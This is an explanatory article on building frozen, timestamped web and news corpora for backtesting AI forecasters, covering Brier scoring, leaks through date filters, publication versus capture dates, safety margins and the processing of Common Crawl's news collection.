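# Frozen, timestamped corpora for backtesting AI forecasters

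## Why a test on past questions needs a fixed record of the past

An AI forecaster is a computer program that estimates the probability of future events. Most current ones combine a large language model, which is a program trained on a very large body of text, with a tool that searches for relevant news and data. A backtest measures how good the forecaster's estimates are by running it on questions whose outcomes people already know, as if the date were earlier. Financial analysts routinely do the same with trading rules, running them over old prices to see what they would have earned. A frozen corpus is a stored collection of documents that replaces the open web during a backtest and stays the same from one run to the next.

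The most direct way to test a forecaster is to ask it about open questions, record its forecasts, and score them once the outcomes are known. This needs no corpus, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls it the gold standard, but it is slow. ForecastBench, a public benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, collects forecasts on unresolved questions every two weeks. According to *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds), the first questions resolve after 14 days and a system enters the ranking after 50. The wait is that long because *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found that a reliable estimate takes about 50 days of predictions. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, submitted its first round of forecasts on 31 August 2025 and was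 due to enter the ranking on 20 October. ForecastBench (2025) also asks for forecasts up to 3,650 days ahead, and the longest of these can't be scored for ten years.

A developer who wants to know whether a reworded instruction helps cannot wait seven weeks for every variant. A backtest gives the answer at once, and the developer can repeat it on the same questions with one thing changed. Start-ups already give their systems snapshots of past data and run the same past event repeatedly, according to the Hindustan Times report *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The report appeared after an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, in September 2026.

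A person who knows how past events turned out cannot be tested on them as if they didn't. *Backtesting with LLMs*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, gives the example of a human trader, who cannot forget Brexit in order to report what he would have done before it. A language model cannot forget on request either, but its training data have a stated end date, called the knowledge cutoff, and in principle the model does not know about events after it.

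FutureSearch gives the example of the New York mayoral election of November 2025. Suppose a tester wants to know what chance of winning a forecaster would have given Zohran Mamdani in June of that year. June 2025 is then the as-of date, written t0, from which the forecaster is supposed to look ahead. The forecaster may use only what was public by t0. If the model's training data end by then, they don't include the result. But a serious forecaster also does research, and the first encyclopedia article it opens about Mamdani today will give the result.

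### How the score works

The usual yardstick is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes", and let y be 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it turned out to be no. The score for that question is

(p − y)²

and the score for a whole test is the average over its questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% on something that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09; the same forecast on something that does not happen scores 0.49. A forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question, whatever happens, because 0.5 squared is 0.25 in both cases. A perfect forecaster scores 0. The formula also rewards honesty, in the sense that a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes.

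Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always states the correct base rate b, the frequency with which events of that type happen, can expect a score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for events with a 50% chance and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. Since lower scores are better, a set full of unlikely events makes forecasters look skilled. A backtest can sensibly compare two forecasters, or one forecaster under two conditions, only on the same questions.

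The disputed differences between AI and human forecasters are small. In autumn 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported difficulty-adjusted scores on ForecastBench of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described live results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Some earlier claims that AI had caught up came from backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists one in which the AI scored 0.108 against a superforecaster median of 0.111 on rounds that had already resolved. The review treats such results as inconclusive and calls for live tests. A margin of 0.003 is meaningful only if the test is accurate to within about 0.003.

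### Five conditions for a trustworthy backtest

A backtest is meant to reproduce the score the forecaster would have earned by answering the same questions live on the as-of date. It can do this only if five conditions hold.

1. Every document's content existed by the as-of date. If a document contains later information, the forecaster may simply read the outcome there. This is a retrieval leak. It lowers the Brier score, so the forecaster looks better than it is.

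2. Later events did not influence which documents the search finds or ranks first. When they do, the result is a ranking leak. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. Every page in such a list can be truly old and the selection still carries a hint. The push is again towards a better score, though Paleka and colleagues offer their subtler examples as strong suspicion and did not measure the effect.

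3. The corpus holds a fair share of what was then public. A coverage gap usually raises the Brier score and makes the forecaster look worse, because live it would have found the poll or the court filing that the corpus lacks. It can also work the other way. Paleka and colleagues observe that a tester who throws out a page because someone updated it also throws out what the page contained before the update. If the old version pointed to the wrong outcome, its removal spares the forecaster a mistake it might have made.

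4. The choice of questions does not give away outcomes. Suppose a tester in 2025 takes a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and keeps it because it has resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows when the test is taking place can deduce that the answer is no. This is a question-selection leak, and it lowers the score of any forecaster that notices.

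5. The model's weights hold nothing from after the as-of date. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and whatever the model knows without looking it up resides in them. If the training text described the outcome, the model can recall it where it ought to predict. This memory leak lowers the score too.

Leaked answers raise a forecaster's score and gaps in the corpus lower it, so a corpus with both may still produce a believable score. A believable score is therefore not evidence that the corpus is sound. A single tool can also cause both errors. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) points out that a filter on publication dates drops undated pages, even those anyone could have read at the time, and admits pages that were rewritten later but kept their old dates.

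A partial leak of the outcome reduces a forecaster's Brier penalty more than proportionally, as *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows. The paper considers leaks from a model's memory and assumes that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction w of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. The remaining error is then (1 − w) times the honest error, and because the Brier score squares the error, the score falls to (1 − w)² of its honest value. Suppose an honest forecaster gives 40% to an event that then happens, for a score of 0.36. A hint that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09, which removes three quarters of the penalty. The assumption is a simplification because it leaves out leaks that mislead, but the algebra is the same whether the hint came from the model's weights or from a sidebar on a web page.

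### What a search engine's date filter lets through

Because building a corpus takes work, most backtests of forecasters that search the web have used an ordinary search engine instead. They restrict results to pages from before the as-of date, for instance with Google's "before:" operator, or discard pages whose stated publication date is too late. These filters can let later information through. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but highlighted the prize. A few such examples don't show whether the problem is rare.

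In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited date-filtered web search using 393 resolved questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The questions had resolution dates from 2021 to 2025. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question, and they ran the queries through Google with the "before:" filter set to the day the question opened. They collected about 100 distinct pages per question, 38,879 in total, and fetched each page as it stood at the time of the audit. A parallel run with DuckDuckGo's date-range filter returned usable results for 389 of the questions and 34,454 pages.

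Nobody reads 70,000 pages by hand, so a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, acted as judge. It received the question, the correct answer, the cutoff date and the page, and graded the page from 0 to 4:

- 0: nothing from after the cutoff, or nothing relevant to the question
- 1: later information on the topic that would not help a forecaster
- 2: a weak hint about the direction of the answer
- 3: a major signal, or a decisive answer to part of the question
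- 4: the answer itself

The judge's instructions included an invented question about whether two countries would ratify a treaty by 2024. For this question, a copyright line with the year 2024 scores 0, news that one country's parliament introduced a ratification bill in 2023 scores 3, and an official register showing whether both countries ratified the treaty scores 4.

On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page with a major leak (grade 3 or 4), and 41% had at least one page that gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo, the shares were 81% and 55%. About a third of all pages from either engine contained some information from after the cutoff, relevant or not. That share was highest for the oldest questions, at more than 46% on both engines for cutoffs in 2021 and 2022, compared with about 27% for cutoffs in 2025. This fits the idea that older pages have had more time to pick up later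 material. The 2025 figure matters most for current models, because older questions fall before their knowledge cutoffs.

Two people labelled 134 of the documents, and the judge gave the same grade in 76.1% of cases, with grades 0 and 1 counted as one. Its quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.85. That is respectable for single pages, but the headline figures of 71% and 81% count a question as leaking if any one of its hundred or so pages leaks, which magnifies false alarms. The judge gave a 3 to one of the 68 pages that the human annotators graded 0 or 1. An error rate of that size over a hundred pages would falsely flag a good many questions, so the headline figures may well be too high.

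The figures for direct answers look more reliable. None of the 87 pages that people graded 2 or below received a 4 from the judge, and its five mistaken 4s all went to pages that people had graded 3. But 87 pages is a small sample, and El Lahib and colleagues had checked the judge's instructions against this same labelled set while refining them, which tends to inflate the agreement. The judge also made errors in the other direction, missing 8 of the 47 pages on which the annotators saw a major leak. It read only selected passages of very long pages, so it missed any leaks elsewhere on those pages.

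El Lahib and colleagues then tested whether the leaks change forecasts. They chose 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's knowledge cutoff, and that had at least one page graded 4 in the Google run. The same model forecast each question several times, using different groups of pages.

| Pages given to the forecaster | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
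| None | – | 0.244 |
| Grade 0 only | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Grades 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Grades 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Grade 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The model scored 0.242 with clean pages, hardly better than answering 50% every time, and 0.108 with leaking pages. The median forecast missed the outcome by about 32 percentage points with clean pages and about 12 with leaking pages. El Lahib and colleagues attribute the slightly worse result for grade 4 alone to a lack of corroboration, because one misread snippet does more harm when there are fewer than three pages on average.

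The drop of 0.134 does not estimate how much a typical backtest overstates a forecaster's accuracy, because the 93 questions were chosen for having leaks. The forecaster also saw only the leaking pages, which in an ordinary run would be mixed with dozens of clean ones. The judge knew the answers when it picked out those pages, and it was the same model as the forecaster, so both may misread a page in the same way, a risk that El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge. As a rough calculation, if the same drop applied only to the 41% of questions with a direct answer on Google, the score for a whole question set would look about 0.055 better than it should. That is still more than twice the 0.02 gap between the best model and superforecasters in 2025.

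Reading more than 70 clean pages improved the score by only 0.002, so nearly all the apparent benefit of search on these questions came from leaking pages. But removing those pages also removed any legitimate evidence they held, which is the coverage gap of condition 3, so the result doesn't show that search without leaks is useless.

### How later information gets into old pages

El Lahib and colleagues describe four routes by which information from after the cutoff gets past the filter.

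In the simplest case, someone updates the page after it is published. One question, opened on 11 November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The date filter returned a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017. Its maintainers had kept adding to it, and by the time of the audit it listed launches through 2023, so the page contained the answer even though its first publication date was correct.

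Related-article boxes also reveal later information, even when the article itself hasn't changed. For the same question, the filter returned a 2016 article whose main text contained nothing later than the cutoff, so a tester who checked only that text would have passed it. But the website also displayed links to other articles, and one snippet described a North Korean launch in December 2023.

A page's metadata, such as the date of its last update, can also be wrong. One question, open from 18 November 2021, was whether another state would join NATO before 2024. A page retrieved for it was marked as last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. The standard second check, extracting the date from the page and comparing it with the as-of date, would not catch this because the extracted date is wrong.

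The fourth route is an omission that reveals the answer. A question from October 2021 asked whether there would be a war between the United States and Iran by 2024. The filter returned a CNN timeline of the conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025, which listed no war. A reader can infer the answer from this, although no sentence on the page states it. The judge's instructions capped such cases at grade 3, since an omission is weaker evidence than a statement. These leaks are hard to remove because a program that deletes sentences about later events has nothing to delete. The filter let this page through even though its web address contains the date June 2025, more than three years after the cutoff.

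In *TEMPO* (2026), a study of how to train models to respect a cutoff, financial news about later developments passed a hard date filter in a stock-ranking task. For one model, Qwen3-30B, the measured leakage rate was 9.8% with filtered retrieval and 5.4% with only an instruction to respect the cutoff. Tao and colleagues later found that information also leaked through the date filters of commercial search services.

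El Lahib and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards on retrieval or a move to frozen, time-stamped snapshots of the web. They tested neither and leave the comparison to future work, so their audit is strong evidence against date filters but only indirect evidence for snapshots. That indirect evidence is good for condition 1, because all four routes depend on the forecaster reading a page as it stands today. A copy saved in November 2021 could not have listed the launches of 2023, displayed a snippet about one of them, mentioned Finland's accession or covered the years to 2025, whatever date appeared on the page. However, the copy has to be saved by the as-of date. If a tester downloads and stores today's pages, the corpus will stay the same between runs but will still contain all of these leaks.

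## Publication date, modification date and capture time

A saved copy of a web page can have three dates. The publication date and modification date are the website's records of when the page first appeared and when it last changed, and either may be missing, wrong or out of date. The capture time is when a crawler or archive saved the copy, according to the clock of the computer that saved it.

Only the capture time limits what the copy can contain. A copy that a crawler saved at noon on 5 March holds no news from that afternoon, whatever dates appear on the page. The publication date doesn't limit the content, because the website may have rewritten the text since. A correct modification date would limit the article's text, but not a related-articles box beside it. Websites don't always keep that date correct, as with the page on Finland and NATO in El Lahib and colleagues' audit.

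One exception is a page that loads part of its content separately. Klimin (2026) notes in *ReGKG-2025* that an archive may replay such a page with HTML from one date and data from another. The copy is then only as old as its newest part.

A backtest depends on when information became public, which can be long after the event it describes. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives the example of British economic growth in the second quarter of 2026. The quarter ended on 30 June, but the Office for National Statistics did not publish its first estimate until 13 August. A forecaster with an as-of date of 1 July must not see that estimate, even though it covers April to June.

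### Two rules for admitting a document

Write p for a document's publication date and c for its capture time. A builder can let the forecaster read the document under either of these rules:

- the publication rule: p ≤ t0
- the capture rule: c ≤ t0

A crawler can't save a page before it is published, so if the dates are correct, p is never later than c. Every document that passes the capture rule then also passes the publication rule. The rules differ only for documents with p ≤ t0 < c, which were published by the as-of date but saved after it. The website could have changed the text between t0 and c, and the publication date would not show it.

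Suppose the as-of date is 2 March and the question is who will win a football match on 4 March. Three documents have a stated publication date of 1 March.

| Document | Crawler saves it on | Publication rule | Capture rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match preview, which the website overwrites with the score on 4 March | 5 March | Admits it, score included | Excludes it |
| Article that never changes | 3 March | Admits it | Excludes it |
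| Second match preview, which the website also overwrites on 4 March | 1 March | Admits it, without the score | Admits it, without the score |

The publication rule wrongly admits the overwritten preview, an example Tao and colleagues also use, because its publication date is correct but its text is from three days later. The capture rule wrongly excludes the unchanged article, which anyone could have read on 2 March. Both rules handle the second preview correctly because the crawler captured it soon after publication.

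The leaking preview and the harmless article both have a publication date before t0 and a capture time after it, so the dates alone cannot separate them. Unless an earlier copy exists, someone has to read the page and judge whether its text was public by t0. Wang and colleagues use a language model that makes this judgment for live web pages and withholds any page whose timing stays unclear. A builder who does not want to review pages has to either include some that leak or exclude some that are harmless.

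*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak in a trial of the Brave search service with a date limit. On a simulated 30 January 2026, the forecasting agent searched for the favourites in the women's downhill race at the Winter Olympics. One result was a fan-wiki page dated 9 January whose snippet listed the medallists of a race held on 8 February.

### What the capture rule costs

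The capture rule withholds each article until the crawler has saved it. Klimin measured the delay between publication and capture while filling a gap of about 17 days in GDELT, a database of worldwide news coverage, with 281,620 articles from two archives. Where the page gave a publication time exact to the minute, the median delay was 1.2 hours for Common Crawl, an organisation that crawls the web and publishes the copies, and 5.7 hours for the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old pages. The capture rule therefore withholds a typical article for a few hours. These medians cover only articles that an archive saved. At most 25,003 of the records came from Common Crawl, so its median rests on a much smaller sample than the Wayback Machine's.

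A few hours matter a great deal for a question that resolves tomorrow but very little for one that resolves in two months. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on longer questions. They built an archive of about 20.1 million pages from Common Crawl's news collection, all captured before 1 July 2026, and added the last revision before that date of each of 684 Wikipedia articles. Eight models then forecast 287 questions with no research tools, with this archive alone, or with the archive plus screened web search. Scores are on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100.

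The archive alone raised the average score by about 2.7 points and the combination raised it by 3.4, so a corpus under the strict capture rule delivered about four fifths of the improvement. Slow crawling explains at most part of the remaining fifth, because web search also reaches sites that the crawler never visits. The difference between the archive and the combination may even be noise, since it was not statistically distinguishable from zero for any of the eight models, and the capture rule seems to lower scores only slightly on questions like these.

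*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that recent news is valuable. It replayed events from Polymarket, a prediction market, at a series of past dates and gave twelve models access to the news up to each date. The mean Brier score with research tools was about a tenth lower in the last third of an event than in the first third, while scores without tools stayed flat. The improvement was largest on dates with more new evidence. However, Forecast-Dojo dates most of its articles by their metadata, and leaks would produce a similar pattern, because late in an event even a page overwritten shortly after its stated date could contain the outcome.

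### How builders date their documents

Forecast-Dojo holds 18.8 million articles, also from Common Crawl's news collection. For each article, Ye and colleagues use a program that looks for a publication date and, separately, a modification date. It searches the page's metadata (labels that websites embed for search engines and social networks) in a fixed order of preference and takes the first date of each kind that it finds. For the publication date, it starts with the structured description of the article itself and ends with any time tag in the page's code. It discards dates with a year before 2010 or after 2030. If no usable date remains, it uses the crawl time.

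This method assigned a publication date to 58.6% of articles, a modification date to 28.3% and the crawl time to 13.1%. A later modification date seems to override the publication date. Websites that state a modification date usually state a publication date too, so modification dates would be unlikely to decide 28.3% of cases if the publication date always had priority. Ye and colleagues also guard against leaks that occur when a website updates a page without changing the dates in its metadata, which fits this reading. If publication dates always had priority, updates would leak even when the website had recorded them.

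Whether the match preview leaks the score then depends on the website. If the site records a modification on 4 March, the preview is dated 4 March and is hidden from a forecaster working as of 2 March. Otherwise it is dated 1 March, and the forecaster can see the score. The 13.1% of articles without a usable date are the safest in the corpus, because the program uses the capture rule for them. Every article had a crawl time, so Ye and colleagues could have applied that rule to all of them.

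Ye and colleagues added a check on content. For each event, one language model wrote 8 to 14 search queries, and another read the 15 highest-ranked articles among those dated at least two days before the market closed. They dropped the event if the second model found signs of the outcome. This catches obvious leaks, but the forecaster can make up to 400 tool calls at every step and read far more than those 15 articles. The second model also was not given the outcome, so it was less likely to drop events unfairly but also less likely to spot subtle leaks.

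Removing duplicates can make dating errors worse. When several sites carry nearly the same story, Forecast-Dojo keeps the copy with the earliest publication date. This is sensible if all the dates are right, but if some are wrong, it favours copies whose dates are too early, which can let in text written after the backtest's cutoff date.

How often dates are missing or wrong depends on where the documents come from. ForecastGym stores search results that Tao and colleagues collected while the questions were still open, so every document was public by its retrieval time. Only 36.8% of these documents carried a date, and a strict publication rule would have excluded the other 63.2%. Of the documents with a date, 6.7% gave one later than the retrieval time, which is impossible for a true publication date. Most of these were previews and results pages that carried the date of an upcoming match.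 Klimin found the same problem in 2.9% of the recovered articles and suggests errors in extracting the date, or changes to the page, as possible causes.

These impossible dates do little harm in a backtest, since a date that is too late only keeps a document out for a while. A date that is too early is dangerous because it can let later information into the backtest. Comparing it with the capture time does not reveal the error, since a page with an early date and a late capture may be a correctly dated old article that the crawler reached late. The 6.7% and 2.9% figures therefore show that stated dates are unreliable, but they don't estimate how many dates are too early.

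Tao and colleagues still hide the future-dated documents from the forecaster as a precaution. Under a rule based only on capture time, this excludes usable documents unnecessarily, because each saved copy was public when it was captured, whatever date it carried.

### Safety margins

A builder who relies on stated dates can leave a gap between the latest news the forecaster may read and the moment the outcome becomes known. Several problems call for such a gap, and its required length depends on the problem.

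Many pages give only the day of publication. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026), a study of how AI services might pay publishers, depended on knowing which outlet had published first. Of its 7,553 web addresses, 966 had no publication time, and another 3,043, or 40%, had a time of exactly midnight, which suggests that only the day was known. Only 33.3% of pages from well-known outlets had a time exact to the minute, compared with 58.4% of pages from other outlets. In Klimin's collection, 15.7% of articles had only a day, and most of these were also timestamped midnight.

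When a date without a time is stored as midnight, a report published at eight in the evening appears to have existed twenty hours earlier. A filter set to noon that day lets it through, so the forecaster can see news from after the cutoff. A builder can avoid this by treating a bare date as the end of that day, or by excluding the as-of day. Either way, the corpus loses up to a day of news.

Time zones add to the problem. An article published in Los Angeles at 8 p.m. on 1 March comes out at 4 a.m. on 2 March in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the usual standard for computer records. If the page states only "1 March" and the program reads this as a UTC date, the article enters the corpus under a day when nobody could have read it.

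Forecast-Dojo filters by whole UTC days and includes the forecast day itself. Ye and colleagues compare the models with market prices averaged over a UTC day. A model can therefore read an evening report while the market average still includes that morning's prices. This favours the models slightly, but all twelve still trailed the market, so the bias does not undermine that finding.

Ye and colleagues make every forecast at least two days before a market closes to keep the outcome from the forecaster. They note that reports on the closing day may already reveal the result, and that time zone differences blur the boundary with the day before. Two days are enough to avoid both problems, as long as the result doesn't become known well before the market closes.

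Whether a margin also stops overwritten pages follows from the dates. Let r be the moment when the outcome becomes known. A document can contain the outcome and still pass the publication rule only if p ≤ t0 and c ≥ r. Taken together, these conditions require

c − p ≥ r − t0

For the outcome to leak, the delay between a page's stated publication and its capture must be at least as long as the time from the as-of date to the outcome. The match preview was captured four days after its stated publication, and the match came two days after the as-of date. The score therefore leaks even with Forecast-Dojo's buffer, which allows forecasts as late as 2 March for a market closing on 4 March.

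A longer margin stops more of these leaks. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built OpenForesight, a set of about 52,000 forecasting questions that a language model wrote from news articles. They gave their forecasters only articles dated at least a month before a question's resolution date. A page can then reveal the outcome only if the crawler saved it a month or more after its stated date. This rule would easily exclude the match preview. It would exclude the fan-wiki page on the downhill race by only one day, because the page is dated 9 January and the cutoff for 8 February is 8 January.

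Pages that a website maintains for years can still pass. The database of North Korean missile launches in El Lahib and colleagues' audit first appeared in 2017, so no practical margin would exclude it. Forecast-Dojo would exclude the database because its corpus begins in March 2025 and it discards every document with an earlier assigned date. This also leaves forecasters without older background documents. Together, the limits at the start and end of the corpus's date range removed about 823,000 documents.

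The inequality concerns only the outcome. A page saved ten days after its stated date can contain ten days of later news, such as an injury to a key player, however far away the match is. A margin therefore reduces leaks of the outcome much more than leaks of information that helps predict it.

The month also helps when article dates are correct. Newspapers sometimes report an event late, so a question written from such a report may have a resolution date well after the answer became public. A correctly dated article from before the resolution date can then contain the answer. For their test questions, Chandak and colleagues had a language model with web search look for the earliest date on which each question was resolved, and kept only the 64% that resolved after May 2025.

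A month is not always enough here either. Goel and colleagues discarded a question about which country a regional health body would review alongside the United States at a meeting on 13 April 2026. The body named Mexico on 16 January, and a model with web search judged that a careful reader could have worked out the answer by 11 November 2025, five months before the meeting.

A one-month gap withholds the final month's news from the forecasters, but Chandak and colleagues found that the retrieved articles still improved accuracy by 9 to 18%, depending on the model. Some of those models had finished training long before the questions resolved, so month-old news was new to them. Measuring how much accuracy the forecasters lost by missing the final month would take a second run with a shorter gap.

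### Are news crawls "reliably dated"?

Chandak and colleagues chose Common Crawl's news collection because it offers fixed monthly snapshots with "accurate dates". Goel and colleagues call the same snapshots "reliably dated" and add that future updates do not affect them. Both claims are fair for the capture time, because the crawler records it automatically and later changes to the website cannot alter the saved copy.

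But FutureSim releases each of its 7.36 million articles to agents by publication date rather than capture time, and the claim is much weaker for publication dates. In Forecast-Dojo, which draws on the same collection, more than four in ten articles ended up with something other than a publication date. Klimin's impossible dates and the many pages stamped at midnight also suggest that publication dates are unreliable, although most of those pages came from other sources. Capture also protects only against later updates, so the copy includes any changes the website made between publication and capture.

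FutureSim is also more exposed to leaks than OpenForesight because it keeps no gap between the latest articles agents can read and a question's resolution. Its questions stay open until they resolve, and agents can read everything with a publication date up to the current simulated day. On the last day before a question resolves, a one-day delay between publication and capture is enough to leak the answer.

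The damage is still probably modest. If the crawler captures half of the articles within an hour or two of publication, most of those have little time to change. The results are also evidence against widespread leakage. The best agent in FutureSim answered 25% of the questions correctly, and none of the top four models had the right answer at the end on 229 of the 330 questions. Agents with easy access to the outcomes would have done far better. The answers to a few questions may still have leaked, which can matter when two systems have similar scores.

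A news crawl supplies both dates, so a builder can measure the exposure directly by counting the documents saved more than a day, a week or a month after their stated date and reading a sample from each group. Wang and colleagues chose the simpler remedy of admitting articles from the same collection by capture time and accepting the loss of a few hours of news. The loss is greater when the nearest saved copy of a page is weeks older than the as-of date.

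## Common Crawl and its news collection

Common Crawl runs two crawls. The general crawl covers pages of every kind and comes out about once a month. The news collection, CC-News, contains only news articles and grows continuously. Forecast-Dojo, OpenForesight and FutureSim draw on CC-News, as does the archive that Wang and colleagues built under the capture rule.

Common Crawl keeps the news collection separate so that it can release news faster. According to its *News Dataset Available* (2016), a monthly schedule is "not well-adapted" to developing events, and a smaller collection lets the organisation publish its files shortly after writing them. The collection's current page, *News Crawl*, gives the same explanation. The news crawl also runs on different software, StormCrawler, which can fetch pages continuously and add new sites quickly.

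StormCrawler finds articles through feeds and news sitemaps, which are lists of new articles that websites publish for programs to read. In *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) extracted the text of the entire collection. They point out that nobody applies formal criteria for inclusion, so CC-News favours outlets that maintain such lists. In *News Dataset Available*, a message to Common Crawl's mailing list, Nagel (2016) reported about 50,000 articles a day from over 1,000 sites. By April 2026 the collection held 1.357 billion articles from about 103,000 web domains, an average of about 380,000 a day.

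Accounts of the collection differ in their details. Hugging Face's *infini-news-corpus*, the download page for the data from Lazzaroni and colleagues, describes weekly snapshots and a crawler that returns to a curated list of news domains. Chandak and colleagues describe monthly snapshots. Common Crawl describes daily files, which it lists by month. Sparse documentation may explain the differences. According to *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world*, a University of Graz blog post by the Infini-News team, the main description of CC-News is still the 2016 announcement.

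The files are in WARC (Web ARChive) format, which preserves each website's response as the crawler received it, together with the capture time. File names also contain a date and time, such as 26 September 2016 at 21:18:09 in CC-NEWS-20160926211809-00000.warc.gz. A builder can therefore apply the capture rule to every article in the collection.

### Why forecasting tests prefer the news collection

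Under the capture rule, an article from the general crawl may be unavailable to a forecaster for weeks after publication. If a newspaper publishes a story on 12 March and the next monthly crawl reaches it on 5 April, a forecaster with an as-of date of 20 March cannot read it. The delay is usually much shorter for CC-News, since Klimin found a median of about an hour for articles recovered from Common Crawl.

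Lazzaroni and colleagues provide weaker evidence on the same point. They counted articles by month of capture and by month of publication, and the two counts usually differed by less than a million. But monthly totals can agree even when many articles are captured late, as long as a similar number of late articles carry over from the month before.

The other advantage is that the news crawler seldom seems to save the same page twice, whereas the general crawl can save a page again in later months. Neither of Common Crawl's descriptions gives a rule for returning to a saved page, but Forecast-Dojo reports that keeping only one document per web address removed 194,940 of 26.5 million documents, or 0.7%.

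Repeat visits are dangerous for a builder who filters pages by publication date. The database of North Korean missile launches in El Lahib and colleagues' audit, for example, would pass the filter in every monthly crawl, with more launches listed each time. It would probably not appear in CC-News, since feeds mostly list new articles. Filtering by publication date is therefore less risky with CC-News than with the general crawl.

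The general crawl suits work that needs breadth more than exact timing. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) used 114 of its releases to study how to keep a language model up to date as new data arrive.

### From archive files to a searchable corpus

Forecast-Dojo is the best documented of the three builds. Ye and colleagues started with 7,163 CC-News files covering March 2025 through May 2026. From each page they extracted the title, summary, main text, web address, capture time and any dates that the website stated. They dropped pages without a title or text and kept only those that a language classifier labelled as English with at least 50% confidence. Lazzaroni and colleagues found that only about 37% of CC-News is in English, so the language filter probably removed more pages than any other step.

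The next filters come from projects that select text for training language models. Among other things, they require an article to have between 50 and 100,000 words, at least five sentences, and closing punctuation on at least 12% of its lines. These rules remove menus, spam and fragments, but they can also create coverage gaps by removing pages a forecaster may need. A table of poll results has few sentences and little punctuation, and a news flash may have only two sentences. Ye and colleagues do not measure how much useful evidence the filters discard.

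| Step | Articles removed | Articles left |
|---|---|---|
| Language and quality filters | – | 26,533,747 |
| Same web address | 194,940 | 26,338,807 |
| Same headline within seven days | 5,563,879 | 20,774,928 |
| Nearly the same text | 1,124,734 | 19,650,194 |
| Date outside March 2025 to May 2026 | 823,254 | 18,826,940 |

To find articles with nearly the same text, the program breaks each one into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity s of two articles is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together. Nobody can compare 20 million articles pair by pair, so the program calculates 128 short fingerprints for each article. The method, called MinHash, ensures that any one fingerprint matches between two articles with probability s. The program arranges the fingerprints in 8 groups of 16 and treats two articles as duplicates if all 16 match in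 at least one group. The probability of this is

1 − (1 − s¹⁶)⁸

which comes to 99% for a similarity of 0.95, 81% for 0.9 and only 20% for 0.8. The step therefore catches copies that are almost word for word. If a newspaper cuts a fifth from an agency report, the similarity falls to about 0.8, and both versions will usually stay in the corpus.

Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a language model built for search, then converts each article into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. Articles on similar subjects get similar embeddings. When the forecaster sends a query, the program converts it the same way and returns the articles whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

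The program removes articles dated after the as-of date before it ranks the rest, and the order matters. Suppose a forecaster working as of 2 March asks for ten articles about the football match on 4 March. If the program ranked the whole corpus first, match reports from 4 and 5 March might take eight of the ten places. Deleting them would leave two previews, and the forecaster could infer from the shortage that heavy coverage was to come. Filtering by date first gives all ten places to articles dated 2 March or earlier. Later articles cannot change their order either, because each article's score depends only on its own text and the query.

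Later events could still affect the ranking if the embedding model had learned about them in training. Goel and colleagues use the same model for FutureSim and note that its training ended in mid-2025, months before their first test question resolved. Forecast-Dojo's evaluation questions open in March 2026 or later, so they avoid this problem too.

### Keeping the earliest copy

Removing duplicates helps the forecaster, because otherwise a search might return the same agency report ten times. But Ye and colleagues removed about four fifths of their duplicates only because the headline matched another article's. Their program did not compare the texts of these articles, so they call the procedure "duplicate suppression".

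Newspapers often reuse headlines. If a newspaper calls its daily market report "Stocks today", the filter keeps the earliest report and drops any others within seven days, so a forecaster may find Monday's report but not Friday's. The same can happen when an outlet republishes a developing story under an unchanged headline. The forecaster then misses later news that was already public by the as-of date.

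If the program keeps the copy with the earliest date, a story with more copies is more likely to get a date that is too early. For illustration, if 2% of copies carry such a date, a story on one site has a 2% chance of being misdated, while a story on ten sites has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Stories that many sites carry tend to be important, so misdating would be most common among the stories where it could do the most harm.

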